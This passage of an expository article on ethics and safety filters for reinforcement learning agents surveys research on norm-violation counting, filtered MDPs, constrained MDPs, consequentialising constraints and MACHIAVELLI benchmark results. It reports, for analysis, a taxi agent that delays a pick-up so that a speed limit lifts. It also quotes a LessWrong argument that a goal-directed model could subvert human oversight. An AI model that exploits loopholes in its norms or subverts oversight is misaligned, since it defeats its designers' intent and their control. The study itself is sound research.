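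Alcaraz's alternative, π-NoCCHIO, trains the agent to estimate violations as well as reward. It keeps one set of Q-values for future reward and another for future violations. When choosing, it first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one among them with the highest expected reward. In one worked example, an autonomous taxi in a city with a 50 km/h limit has to collect a customer, and there is a parking spot nearby:

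| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. Even a reward of a million for stopping would not change this, because reward only breaks ties between equally compliant actions. If every action involved a violation, the same procedure would choose the action with the fewest violations.

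An agent with this foresight does not obey side constraints. To minimise its expected violations, it will commit one now to avoid two later, which Nozick's side constraints forbid. Many people would object to this when the norms concern killing, though few would when they concern parking. Whether a different goal could reproduce a side constraint exactly is a separate question about how to write objectives.

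Counting violations also requires some way to compare them. π-NoCCHIO can give norms different weights or rank them. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise fixed rankings in discussing another design, which maximises the reward for the most important value first and then works down the list. The child's welfare matters more than the dinner promise, but in other situations keeping a promise might matter more than a child's welfare. A promise to bring someone insulin, for example, plausibly outweighs helping a child look for a lost toy. A filter that ranks violations well therefore has to account for how much is at stake each time.

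Sometimes the conflict is only apparent. Neufeld describes a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital and argues that there is no reason to penalise the speeding. *Consequentializing Constraints* distinguishes between infringing and violating a constraint. The driver infringes the constraint by doing what it forbids, but violates it only if doing so is wrong. To block only violations, a filter needs information about the exceptions. Neufeld considers it an open research question how a learning system should distinguish this kind of conflict from others.

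The dinner promise is different because it still counts after the rescue. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that this can explain why you feel you owe your friend an apology even though you did the right thing. A filter that only returns "allowed" for the rescue keeps no record of the promise, so nothing prompts the apology.

### After a norm has been broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that takes effect when another duty is violated. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a medicine cabinet that an agent must keep full. If the cabinet isn't full, the agent must place an order.

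Such duties are awkward for any evaluator that only distinguishes acceptable situations from unacceptable ones. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains why, using a rule against keeping a dog and a second rule that anyone who has a dog must have a fence. In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every perfect world. No perfect world contains a dog, so this test gives no guidance to someone who already has one. The solution is to rank the imperfect situations:

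$$\text{no dog} \;\succ\; \text{dog and fence} \;\succ\; \text{dog and no fence}$$

Filters make mistakes, so they need a way to handle breaches they failed to prevent. If the evaluator misses a push and someone falls into the river, a rule against pushing does not stop the robot from continuing its delivery. A richer filter would need to detect the breach, rank the possible responses and require the best one. It would also need a memory, because a broken promise, unlike a person in the water, may leave no trace in the current state for a sensor to detect.

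*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows how to check for duties that arise when another duty is broken. The researchers forced an agent to move north, which counted as the breach, and then tested whether it had a duty from that position to reach a checkpoint with probability at least 0.7. It did, because they had placed a high reward on the checkpoint. This method derives duties from the reward function, so it offers little help when the filter exists because the reward omits the norm. Neufeld suggests a larger penalty for breaking both the main duty and the backup duty than for breaking the main one alone, but says it remains to be seen whether an agent can learn to handle these cases without further intervention from the supervisor.

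### Harm that builds up

Memory is also necessary when each step is acceptable but the total is not. Suppose the parcel robot takes a shortcut across a public garden. One crossing leaves no mark, but 400 wear a bare track through the flowers. If the state doesn't record earlier crossings, the filter has to give the last one the same verdict as the first.

A filter with memory could keep a running total H of the harm so far and block any action whose own small harm h would take the total over a limit B:

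$$\text{block } a \text{ if } H + h(s,a) > B$$

The designer then has to choose a unit of harm, a limit and a period after which the total resets. The filter also needs information about other agents. If ten companies each run a robot whose filter allows 100 crossings, the robots can cross the garden 1,000 times in total without any filter stopping them. Repeated small risks raise a similar problem, because the chance of at least one accident grows with every trip.

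Alcaraz's weights address part of this. If a minor violation has weight 0.1 and a serious one has weight 1, eleven minor violations outweigh one serious one. But only violations have weight, so if no norm forbids a single crossing, 400 crossings still add up to zero. The designer has to treat each crossing as slightly wrong or write a norm about the total.

An agent can also use any tolerance for violations to gain reward. Alcaraz tested a more lenient agent that could accept up to one expected violation in exchange for reward. In a grid world, it took a shortcut across the pavement, committing one violation and earning more than the strict version. The tolerance applies to each choice separately, so it does not limit the total number of violations over the agent's lifetime.

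### Moral theories and numerical rewards

In most of the papers that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed, the researchers did not explicitly state which moral theory they were trying to implement. The reviewers classed 12 papers as deontological (based on duties and rules) and 11 as consequentialist (based on outcomes). Another 13 relied on human judgements of value, and only 4 implemented virtue ethics. These counts are rough, because the reviewers generally classed a paper as consequentialist if it did not mention rules or norms.

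According to Knoks and Slavkovik, a reinforcement learner's reward can express how good an action is, or perhaps how strong a reason for it is, because rewards come in degrees. Right and wrong do not, so they apply more naturally to actions and policies, judged by whether these belong to the policy that maximises the relevant reward. Using a single reward also allows only one kind of moral reason and requires that reasons always add up like numbers, which Knoks and Slavkovik doubt.

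Knoks and Slavkovik argue that morality needs at least its own reward function, separate from the one for the task. They therefore deny that the Pac-Man design that switches between two policies has a moral policy, because the reward behind its restrained policy mixes ordinary game rewards with the intended moral penalties. A filter separates morality from the task more cleanly, because its moral standard is entirely outside the task reward and its verdict is all-or-nothing, as right and wrong are. But a verdict alone leaves out the reasons for and against an action, and Knoks and Slavkovik favour systems that can explain their verdicts by such reasons.

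### Norms learned in training

π-NoCCHIO goes furthest towards including those reasons, but it is not a gate. During training, a judge examines the result of each action and sends the agent a violation signal alongside the reward. After training, the developers can remove the judge, and the agent acts on what it has learned.

Alcaraz trained agents for two million steps in a grid world of 100 squares, where a taxi had to deliver a passenger without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping illegally. The best possible score without a violation was 79, and the trained agent scored 77. This is a good result, but a world this small with only three norms provides little evidence about real traffic.

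Developers cannot add or change norms after training, because the agent would have no experience of what the new norms require. A human operator can only switch known norms on or off, and the agent must have trained with those switches. In one test, a random override sometimes enforced the speed limit even when an exception applied, and the agent learned to comply.

A gate has the opposite strengths: developers can edit its rules at any time, but a frozen agent does not plan around them.

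### Ethical or only restrained

Even if a filter stops every push, some philosophers would hesitate to call the robot ethical. Knoks and Slavkovik explain that a fitting response depends on why the agent acts. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders to look good, rather than because people are dying, does not respond fittingly. A filtered robot refrains from pushing only because the filter blocks it.

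A defender of filters can reply that restraint may be all that safety requires. The pedestrian stays dry whatever the robot's reasons, and Knoks and Slavkovik themselves accept that it is in our interest to make even rudimentary agents cause as little harm as possible, whether or not they count as moral agents.

This reply works when the norms cover the situation. When they don't, the agent's motivation starts to matter. In one version of Alcaraz's taxi task, waiting carried no penalty until the passenger was on board, and the agent delayed the pick-up until evening, when a taxi with a passenger counted as running late and the speed limit was lifted. The agent committed no violation, but a driver who cared about the purpose of speed limits would not delay a pick-up to avoid them.

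Developers of language models disagree about how much to rely on a model's motivation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have, lists some things Claude should never do and explains the reasons, so that the model can understand and ideally agree with them. Anthropic says in the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that rigid rules like these make a model more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. The company therefore reserves them for a few high-stakes behaviours and relies on Claude's judgement elsewhere.

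A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports the opposite view, that a model which simply obeys instructions is safer than one trained to have long-term goals, because the latter could conclude that it must subvert human oversight for the greater good. This argument supports restraint over moral motivation, but it is limited reassurance about the agents discussed here, because a reward-maximising agent already has the long-term goal of maximising its return, and the filter restricts how it can pursue that goal.

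### Whose norms

A filter can enforce its norms perfectly and still enforce the wrong ones, so specifying a filter includes choosing whose norms to encode. Anthropic makes that choice for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for the model. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, credits the document with transparency but notes that it generally places Anthropic's interests above those of users and operators.

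Alcaraz tries to represent several parties at once. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a set of rules for producing arguments about whether a norm applies. For example, if a norm forbids stopping on the road, the taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are an exception. The police avatar defeats that argument if there is a parking spot nearby, so the norm applies again. A judge combines the arguments into a graph and checks whether the norm still applies.

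The designer still decides who gets an avatar. Alcaraz's example includes the taxi company and the police, and notes that a designer could add the customer or the city. If two arguments defeat each other, the designer's ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them. If the dispute remains unresolved, the judge treats the norm as not in force and records no violation. Arkin's ethical governor has the opposite default and suppresses an attack unless a rule requires the attack.

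## Does adding a filter leave the agent's objective unchanged?

Whether the objective stays the same depends on what "objective" means. The reward function doesn't change, because the filter acts only on actions. The agent's learned policy and Q-values don't change either if the agent is frozen, but they do if it keeps training with the filter in place. The agent and filter together maximise something different from the original objective once the filter blocks an action the agent would have taken.

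### One choice with three actions

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among the same three actions. Action A gives a reward of 10 and is harmful, B gives 8 and is acceptable, and C gives 0 and is the filter's fallback. No choice affects later rounds, so we can count only the current round's reward. The trained agent's Q-values are then 10, 8 and 0, and it always chooses A.

A designer now adds a filter that replaces A with C. A frozen agent proposes A and earns 0 in every round, and A still has the highest Q-value. B was acceptable and would have earned 8. If the filter instead executes the agent's next-best permitted action, B, the same agent earns 8 with the same Q-values.

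An agent that keeps learning with the filter in place can find B by itself. Each time it proposes A, it receives 0, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the Q-learning update lowers its estimate of A's value from 10 to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29. After the third blocked proposal, B has the highest estimated value and the agent switches to it. Nobody has edited the reward function, and A would still earn a reward of 10 if the filter let it through.

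A designer who does edit the reward function has to choose the size of the penalty. A penalty of 1 on A leaves it worth 9, so an agent trained on the new reward still chooses A. A penalty of 3 leaves it worth 7, and B becomes the best action.

| Arrangement | Reward for A as written | Agent proposes | Action executed | Task reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | A | A | 10 |
| Frozen agent, fallback C | 10 | A | C | 0 |
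| Frozen agent, next-best permitted action | 10 | A, then B | B | 8 |
| Agent trained behind the filter | 10 | B | B | 8 |
| Penalty of 1, no filter | 9 | A | A | 10 |
| Penalty of 3, no filter | 7 | B | B | 8 |

The penalty has to exceed 2, the difference between A and B. Like the penalty for a push on the bridge, it has to increase if the reward for the harmful action increases.

The next-best rule does as well as retraining here only because each round doesn't affect the next. Suppose the same three actions are in a room on the left, and a room on the right has a single harmless action with a reward of 9. Ignoring discounting, the frozen agent goes left because it learned that the left room is worth 10, but the filter then limits it to 8. An agent trained behind the filter learns that the left room is worth only 8 and goes right. The frozen Pac-Man agent had the same problem when it kept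 heading into positions where the supervisor removed its best move.

Learning behind a filter also depends on which action the agent records. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, note that some algorithms can store either the proposed action or the executed one. If our agent stores its proposal, it learns that A gives a reward of 0. If it stores the executed action, it learns that C gives a reward of 0, which it already knew, so the value of A stays at 10 and the agent keeps proposing A even while it is still training.

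### The filtered task

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, treat the filter as part of the environment. Write φ(s, a) for the executed action when the agent proposes a in state s. The filtered MDP then has these rewards and transition probabilities:

$$r_\varphi(s,a) = r(s,\varphi(s,a)) \qquad P_\varphi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\varphi(s,a))$$

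The original reward function r appears unaltered on the right of the first equation. The filter changes only the action to which r applies. In the example, an agent that proposes A in the filtered task receives r(C), which is 0.

An agent trained in this task maximises the same formula as before, but over a different set of possible outcomes. Oh and colleagues prove that, with the right filter, this set is exactly the one a safety-minded designer would have chosen.

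Their filter prevents failure, which they define as a set of states that must never occur. The safe set is the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A safe action is one after which every possible next state is still in the safe set. A *perfect*, or least-restrictive, filter always executes a safe action and never alters an action that is already safe. It therefore also blocks a step that is harmless in itself but leads to a state where failure becomes unavoidable.

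The theorem has three parts:

1. **Safe learning.** The agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the learning algorithm proposes.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this type also converges on the filtered task.
3. **Optimality.** The best policy in the filtered task, executed through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that always stays safe. If the learned policy falls short of the first by at most ε, it falls short of the second by at most ε.

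The proof of the third part compares two equations. The best achievable return from a state, V*, satisfies a Bellman equation, which sets it equal to the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of what follows. In the filtered task that equation is

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\ \big\{\, r(s,\varphi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \,\big\}$$

and for an agent restricted to safe actions it is

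$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \,\in\, \text{safe}(s)}\ \big\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \,\big\}$$

The filtered agent may propose any action, but φ turns every proposal into a safe action. Because φ leaves safe actions unchanged, the agent can still execute any of them. Both equations therefore take a maximum over the same executed actions. In the three-action example, the proposals A, B and C earn 0, 8 and 0 in the filtered task, and the permitted actions B and C earn 8 and 0, so the maximum is 8 in both cases.

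Because of the discount factor γ, applying either equation to two different guesses at V* shrinks the gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating this makes any two guesses converge, so there is only one solution, and both tasks share it. A policy's return in the filtered task is the return of the actions the filter executes, so running the policy through the same filter in the real task earns the same return.

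The theorem assumes that training starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the world and the filter don't change over time. It also needs technical conditions on the state and action spaces, and the learning algorithm must still explore enough for its usual convergence proof to hold. The most demanding assumption is that the designer has a perfect filter. If the filter wrongly blocks B, the best filtered return in the example drops from 8 to 0. If it sometimes fails to block A, the agent can earn more than 8 by doing harm.

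Even with a perfect filter, the theorem compares the agent with the best *safe* policy. Our agent earns 8, which is 2 points less than it would earn without a filter, because the filter forbids A. Oh and colleagues describe the separation between safety and performance as complete, and say that designers can train the agent without regard to the filter. They mean that the agent needs no information about the filter. It still has to train with the filter in place, so the theorem's performance guarantee does not extend to a frozen agent.

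The theorem has to be adapted for ethics because Oh and colleagues define failure by states, while many wrongs are acts. A designer could record in the state that a push has occurred and treat every such state as a failure. The filter would then have to prevent every push that anyone could have prevented, which is much harder to guarantee than keeping a car away from a wall.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

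Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two driving tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. In one, a small car had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or leaving a square enclosure. In the other, the car earned reward for driving fast around a circle and had to stay inside the walls.

They built two filters, each from a learned estimate of danger and a learned fallback policy. The *value-based* filter let an action through if the estimate classified it as safe. The *rollout-based* filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and let the action through only if the simulated car reached a safe stop.

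The experiments compared agents trained behind these filters with an ordinary learner whose training episodes ended at the first violation, and with an agent trained using Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method that allows a limited amount of expected harm.

Agents with the rollout-based filter committed no violations across five training runs per task. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either comparison method. The filtered agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of the ordinary learner. On the goal task, CPO earned much less after the same amount of training but caught up when the researchers trained it for longer. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and had the highest final return. Oh and colleagues suggest that it learned faster because the filter prevented crashes, which left more useful driving in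 the training data.

These results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it exactly. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, because both used neural networks to approximate the safe set and the fallback. The researchers also didn't compute the best possible safe return, so it is unknown how close the agents came to it. The absence of violations depended on having a simulator and on a stationary car being safe. Few moral situations have such a reliable fallback, as the example of the child in the river shows.

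### What the agent has learned without the filter

The theorem covers the agent and filter together, but the agent's policy can still be harmful by itself. Suppose the filter replaces A with B instead of C. Proposing A and proposing B then both earn 8, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer either. A policy that always proposes A is optimal in the filtered task, but without the filter it does harm in every round. When the fallback is C, proposing A earns 8 points less than proposing B, so the agent learns to propose B. The agent therefore learns less about what to avoid when the fallback is more helpful.

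Designers can break such ties with a small penalty for each correction. If every blocked proposal reduces the reward by 0.1, proposing A earns 7.9 and proposing B earns 8. But this penalty changes the reward function during training.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect of a filter on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The highest possible return was 250. A drone trained without the filter averaged 222.1 when it flew without the filter and 200.2 when it flew with it. A drone trained with the filter, a moderate penalty for corrections and safe starting positions averaged 214.1 with the filter and 31.2 without it. When they made the penalty ten times larger, the average was 210.7 both with and without the filter.

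The returns with the filter differ little compared with their spread of about 14 to 17 points, so the gain from training behind it is modest. The drop to 31.2 is far larger, because that drone's policy had come to rely on the filter's corrections and was of little use without them. The larger penalty mostly restored the return, but all the drones still broke some limits when they flew without the filter.

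### Constraints with a price

A constrained MDP is another way to combine a goal with restrictions. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes it as an ordinary MDP with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what policies can do. In the usual safety version, the agent maximises its expected return R while keeping its expected total harm H within a budget d:

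$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[H] \le d$$

A standard way to solve this is to turn the constraint into a price. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the amount of reward the agent must give up for each unit of harm over the budget:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \ \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[H] - d\big)$$

Suppose that each choice of A causes one unit of harm and the harm budget is 0.1 units per round. The best policy chooses A in 10% of rounds and B in the rest, which earns an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 per round. The multiplier for this policy is 2, because subtracting 2 from A's reward of 10 makes it equal to B's reward of 8. The penalty had to exceed this same threshold.

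A learning algorithm can find the penalty λ by trial and error. At λ = 1, the agent always chooses A and exceeds the budget, so the algorithm raises the penalty. At λ = 3, the agent always chooses B and uses none of the budget, so the algorithm lowers it. The penalty settles around 2. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that such methods don't prevent violations during training and may need them to learn.

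A designer can defend a small budget for harms that people trade against other things every day, such as noise or wear on a garden path, but a budget for pushing people into a river is harder to defend. The budget limits the average, so an agent can keep to it and still cause a rare disaster. Oh and colleagues chose their categorical version for this reason. They note that it is the extreme case of a constrained MDP, with a budget of zero.

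The penalty in a constrained MDP also can't be treated as a fixed reward. With the penalty λ fixed at 2, choosing A in every round scores as well as choosing it in 10% of rounds, so the penalty alone doesn't keep the agent within its limit. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) proves that, in a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs, some can't be expressed by any stationary reward function, meaning one that stays the same over time. The paper recasts such problems as a game in which one player picks the policy and the other keeps adjusting the reward.

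For an outright ban, however, a fixed penalty can be enough. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 10, the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent always has a permitted action. The highest possible return is 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000. A penalty above 1,000 makes any violation worse than never violating, because no rewards the agent could collect would make up for it. An agent that learns perfectly from this penalised reward will behave like one that learns perfectly behind a perfect filter.

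Neufeld relies on a similar result for weighted sums of task reward and norm violations. If at least one ethical policy exists, some finite weight on violations is large enough to make the ethical policy with the highest task reward optimal. An alternative, used in π-NoCCHIO, is to rank avoiding violations above earning reward, so that the size of the penalty doesn't matter. In the small Pac-Man maze, both methods produced the same policy. Without the supervisor, this policy won 82.0% of games and ate 0.142 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 ghosts per game for an agent trained only on the score.

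### Can every constraint become a goal?

If a large enough penalty can reproduce a ban, constraints and goals may seem to differ only in notation. Moral philosophers have argued about this for decades under the name "consequentialising", which means taking a theory that isn't based on outcomes and finding a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts on which acts are right.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes a recipe that the philosopher James Dreier gave in 1993, which counts whatever features of an act are relevant under a theory among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, the broken promise gets "lexically prior" negative weight, which means no amount of anything else can outweigh it. For our three actions, this weighting ranks outcomes first by whether A happened and then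 by reward, which gives B, C, A.

Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be recast as a consequentialist one. Dreier made a similar claim in 2011, that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* discusses this claim as the Extensional Equivalence Thesis.

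Side constraints are the hard case, because they forbid an act even when it would prevent more acts of the same type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Intuitively, he shouldn't, although two broken promises are worse than one. The usual solution is to let the ranking of outcomes depend on the agent. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so the outcome in which he keeps his promise ranks highest for him, though it might not for a bystander.

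This doesn't yet cover the parcel robot that pushes one person now to avoid pushing two later, because the robot itself commits all three pushes. To forbid the first push, the ranking must also depend on time and treat a push now as worse than any number of pushes later. A gate in effect does this by minimising violations with a discount factor of 0, and the agent plans ahead only for the task reward.

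Brown denies that the recipe always works. He breaks consequentialism into three conditions (agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance) and argues that some moral theories violate each of them. The simplest case is a theory that allows dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. It has no consequentialist counterpart, because if an act is right whenever its outcome is at least as good as any other, at least one of a finite set of acts must be right. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further, arguing that the strategy fails even for standard Kantian and Aristotelian ethics.

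Others accept that the verdicts can match but doubt that this makes the theories the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of someone who thinks lying is wrong because God forbids it. A consequentialist counterpart would agree that lying is wrong, but because outcomes that contain a lie rank lower. Brown compares the worry to paying someone to paint your red house blue and getting a blue replica instead, while your own house stays red. He answers on behalf of the consequentialiser by defining "the good" as whatever ought to be maximised, so that any theory with a matching ranking already counts as consequentialist.

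An engineer can't solve the problem by choosing a definition like this, because the reward function is a particular piece of code that determines what the agent learns. An agent trained with a penalty of 3 and one trained behind a filter both choose B, but they respond differently to change. If the reward for A rises to 20, the filter still keeps its agent from A, but the penalty doesn't. If instead someone removes the filter and both agents continue training, the penalised agent stays with B, while the other will discover A's reward of 10 as soon as it tries A. The equivalence holds between ideal policies in a fixed task, but designers usually add filters because they don't trust the agent to be ideal or the task to stay fixed.

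### Norms that no reward captures

Results in computer science seem to contradict the idea that every norm can become a goal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) represent a task as a set of acceptable policies and look for a reward function that makes those policies better than all the others. They consider Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action but not on what happened before, and prove that some sets have no such reward function. One example is the instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

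A norm of equal treatment shows why. Suppose a care robot visits two patients in turn and gives each a short visit (S) or a long one (L). Two short visits are acceptable and so are two long ones, but treating the patients differently is not. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards at the first and second patient, with any discounting included. Then

$$\underbrace{r_1(S)+r_2(S)}_{\text{both short}} + \underbrace{r_1(L)+r_2(L)}_{\text{both long}} \;=\; \underbrace{r_1(S)+r_2(L)}_{\text{short, long}} + \underbrace{r_1(L)+r_2(S)}_{\text{long, short}}$$

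Whatever reward values the designer picks, the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies exactly which sets of policies a Markov reward can make optimal. Each state must have a list of one or more allowed actions, and the set must consist of all the policies that keep to these lists. The reward can then give 0 for an action on the list and −1 for any other. A ban on pushing has this form, as long as the robot always has some other action.

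A filter that looks only at the present state and the proposed action has the same limit, because it also works from a list of allowed actions for each state. Both S and L are acceptable with each patient, so the filter must allow both every time and cannot prevent unequal treatment. It also cannot enforce a fair lottery between two people with equal claims to help, because helping either one is acceptable. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* makes the corresponding point about rewards with rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing each option with equal probability the only optimal policy.

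Any policy that always makes the same choice in the same state also fits this form, including the wasteful behaviour of the frozen agent and its filter. Choosing C every time is optimal if the reward is 0 for C and −1 for A and B. We can therefore describe the pair as maximising a reward function, but we learn almost nothing from this because the function has no connection with the one the designer wrote.

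Abel and colleagues also developed a practical algorithm for checking whether a reward can express a given task. It compares each acceptable policy with those that differ from it by a single action, then searches for a reward that ranks the acceptable ones higher. It either returns such a reward or establishes that none exists, and its running time grows moderately with the size of the problem. They tested it on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets aren't moral norms, though, so these figures don't measure how often a real norm would fail the test.

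Whether a reward suits a task also depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

The conflict with Dreier and Portmore is smaller than it looks, because the two sides mean different things by an outcome. For Brown, an act's outcome is the whole resulting world, including its history. A ranking of whole worlds can therefore put unequal treatment at the bottom, but a Markov reward can't, because it scores the second visit without any record of the first. If the designer adds the length of the first visit to the state, a reward can penalise a mismatch and a filter can block one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a similar result, in which a simple way of constructing states resolves one of the counterexamples from Abel and colleagues.

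Another option is to keep several scores instead of one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a set of Markov rewards can characterise any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. For the two patients, ignoring discounting, one score could give +1 for a long first visit and −1 for a long second visit, and another could do the reverse. Requiring both totals to be at least zero accepts only equal treatment. This supports Knoks and Slavkovik's view that morality needs its own reward function, and suggests it may sometimes need more than one.

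## How well do filters work on agents that were not trained against them?

A filter can reduce the harm that a frozen agent does, but the reduction and the accompanying loss in performance vary widely between tests. In the most thorough experiment with text games, a filter cut the agent's ethical violations to about the level of random play, but the agent lost about half its points. With language-model agents, a general-purpose judge changed the outcome of only a few tasks. Exact checks on written rules prevented every violation of those rules without making the agents measurably less useful.

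### An early artificial conscience

Text games are convenient for these tests because the agent chooses among actions described in words, so researchers can label the harmful ones in advance. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues labelled 25 such games to create a benchmark called Jiminy Cricket. Their agent used one language model, GPT-2, to suggest commands and Q-learning to choose among them. A second language model, RoBERTa, which they had trained on short examples of everyday right and wrong, served as an "artificial conscience". It scored the immorality of each suggested command, rephrased as a sentence beginning with "I". If the score passed a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the command's Q-value, which in practice ruled the command out.

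To measure harm, the researchers gave each wrong a severity from 1 to 3, with lying at 1, theft at 2 and killing at 3, and added up the severities over an episode. The conscience lowered the average total from 3.13 to 1.90, a drop of 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its table.) The agent made almost the same progress, earning 3.68% of the available score without the conscience and 3.64% with it.

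This small loss of score is only weak reassurance, because an agent that earns less than 4% of the available score gets through very little of a game. Human experts, who earned full marks, had an average harm total of 14.12 even though their routes included few unnecessary immoral actions. Finishing the games therefore seems to require some harm, and the agents rarely got far enough to have to choose between avoiding harm and making progress.

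When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the classifier with the true labels, the harm total dropped to 0.13 and progress to 3.52%, so most of the harm that remained under the conscience came from harmful actions the classifier missed. They also tried changing the reward instead, deducting 0.5 for every action labelled immoral. This lowered the harm total only to 1.26, probably in part because an agent has to commit harmful actions before it can learn from a deduction. However, a deduction can take into account what happened after the action, which the conscience had to guess.

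The conscience was active throughout training, so these results don't show how it would have worked on a frozen agent. The superhero experiments by Al Nahian and colleagues have the same limitation, but they also show how much the wording of an action can matter. On average, their classifier scored "shoot robbers" as more acceptable than unacceptable and "go south" as the reverse. Agents trained on two of the three sets of action descriptions strongly preferred the peaceful way to stop the robbery, but those trained on the third mixed peaceful and violent actions because the classifier had scored some of the wordings the wrong way round.

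### MACHIAVELLI and the test on frozen agents

MACHIAVELLI, from 2023, is much larger, with 134 text games and more than 572,000 scenes. Each scene offers a few choices. In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can snap his neck or take his water and let him live. The labels cover 13 types of ethical violation, including killing, stealing, deception and broken promises. They also cover four forms of power-seeking and any loss of well-being for other characters.

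Mujtaba and colleagues used ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, chosen for how many types of harm they contain. They trained a separate agent on each game for 50,000 steps, with points as the only reward, and then froze it. They also trained one classifier for each type of harm, using games outside the test set. During play, they blended the agent's action probabilities with a classifier's, giving the classifier weight α and the agent 1 − α. The classifier's probabilities come from its raw score C for how likely each choice is to involve the harm in question, with the sign reversed so that a high score makes a choice less likely:

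$$P_{\text{attribute}}(a) = \frac{e^{-C(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-C(a')}}$$

Suppose a scene has two choices: snapping the man's neck, which scores 2, and leaving him alive, which scores −2. The classifier's half of the blend then gives the killing a probability of about 0.02. If both choices had the same score, each would get a probability of 0.5.

As with the robot on the bridge, the blend can't fully block a harmful action while α is below 1. When α is 1, the classifier alone determines every action, even when all the options are harmless and only the agent has information about points, so the blend still isn't a strict gate.

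The violation and power scores in the table are relative to an agent that chooses at random, whose average is set at 100. Points are a percentage of the maximum for each game.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points, no filter | 29.67 | 162.1 | 163.7 |
| Same agent, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 103.1 |
| Same agent, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
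| Same agent, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.65 | 105.7 | 106.3 |
| Oracle, which chooses by the true labels | 13.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 |

At α = 0.5, the agent commits about as many violations as random play and loses 47% of its points. At α = 1, it earns the same points as random play, as expected, since the classifier ignores points. The oracle makes no errors of judgement and still scores only 13.1. Most of the loss therefore comes from letting the filter choose actions instead of the agent, and better classifiers would not recover it.

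The violation totals are harder to interpret, because Mujtaba and colleagues steered each agent away from only one type of harm at a time. Steering an agent away from killing cut its killing score from 162 to 50, and steering one away from deception cut its deception score from 142 to 65. The total of 94.7 is an average over all these agents, so it includes many harms that the classifier in use didn't target. A filter that covered every type at once might lower the total further. The researchers found that total violations fell when they tested some pairs of harms together, but they didn't test all ten types at once.

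Ten games is also a small sample given how much the games differ. The unfiltered agent's trespassing score averaged 197 with a standard deviation of 325. The reductions in trespassing, spying and stealing were not statistically significant, though most of the other reductions were.

### How much the classifiers contributed

In the extended version of the study, Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the blend in reverse, so that the classifiers steered the same frozen agents towards harm. This works as a check on these totals, because if ethical judgement caused the drop from 162 violations, the reversal should have kept the number high or raised it.

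| α | Violations, steered away from harm | Violations, steered towards harm |
|---|---|---|
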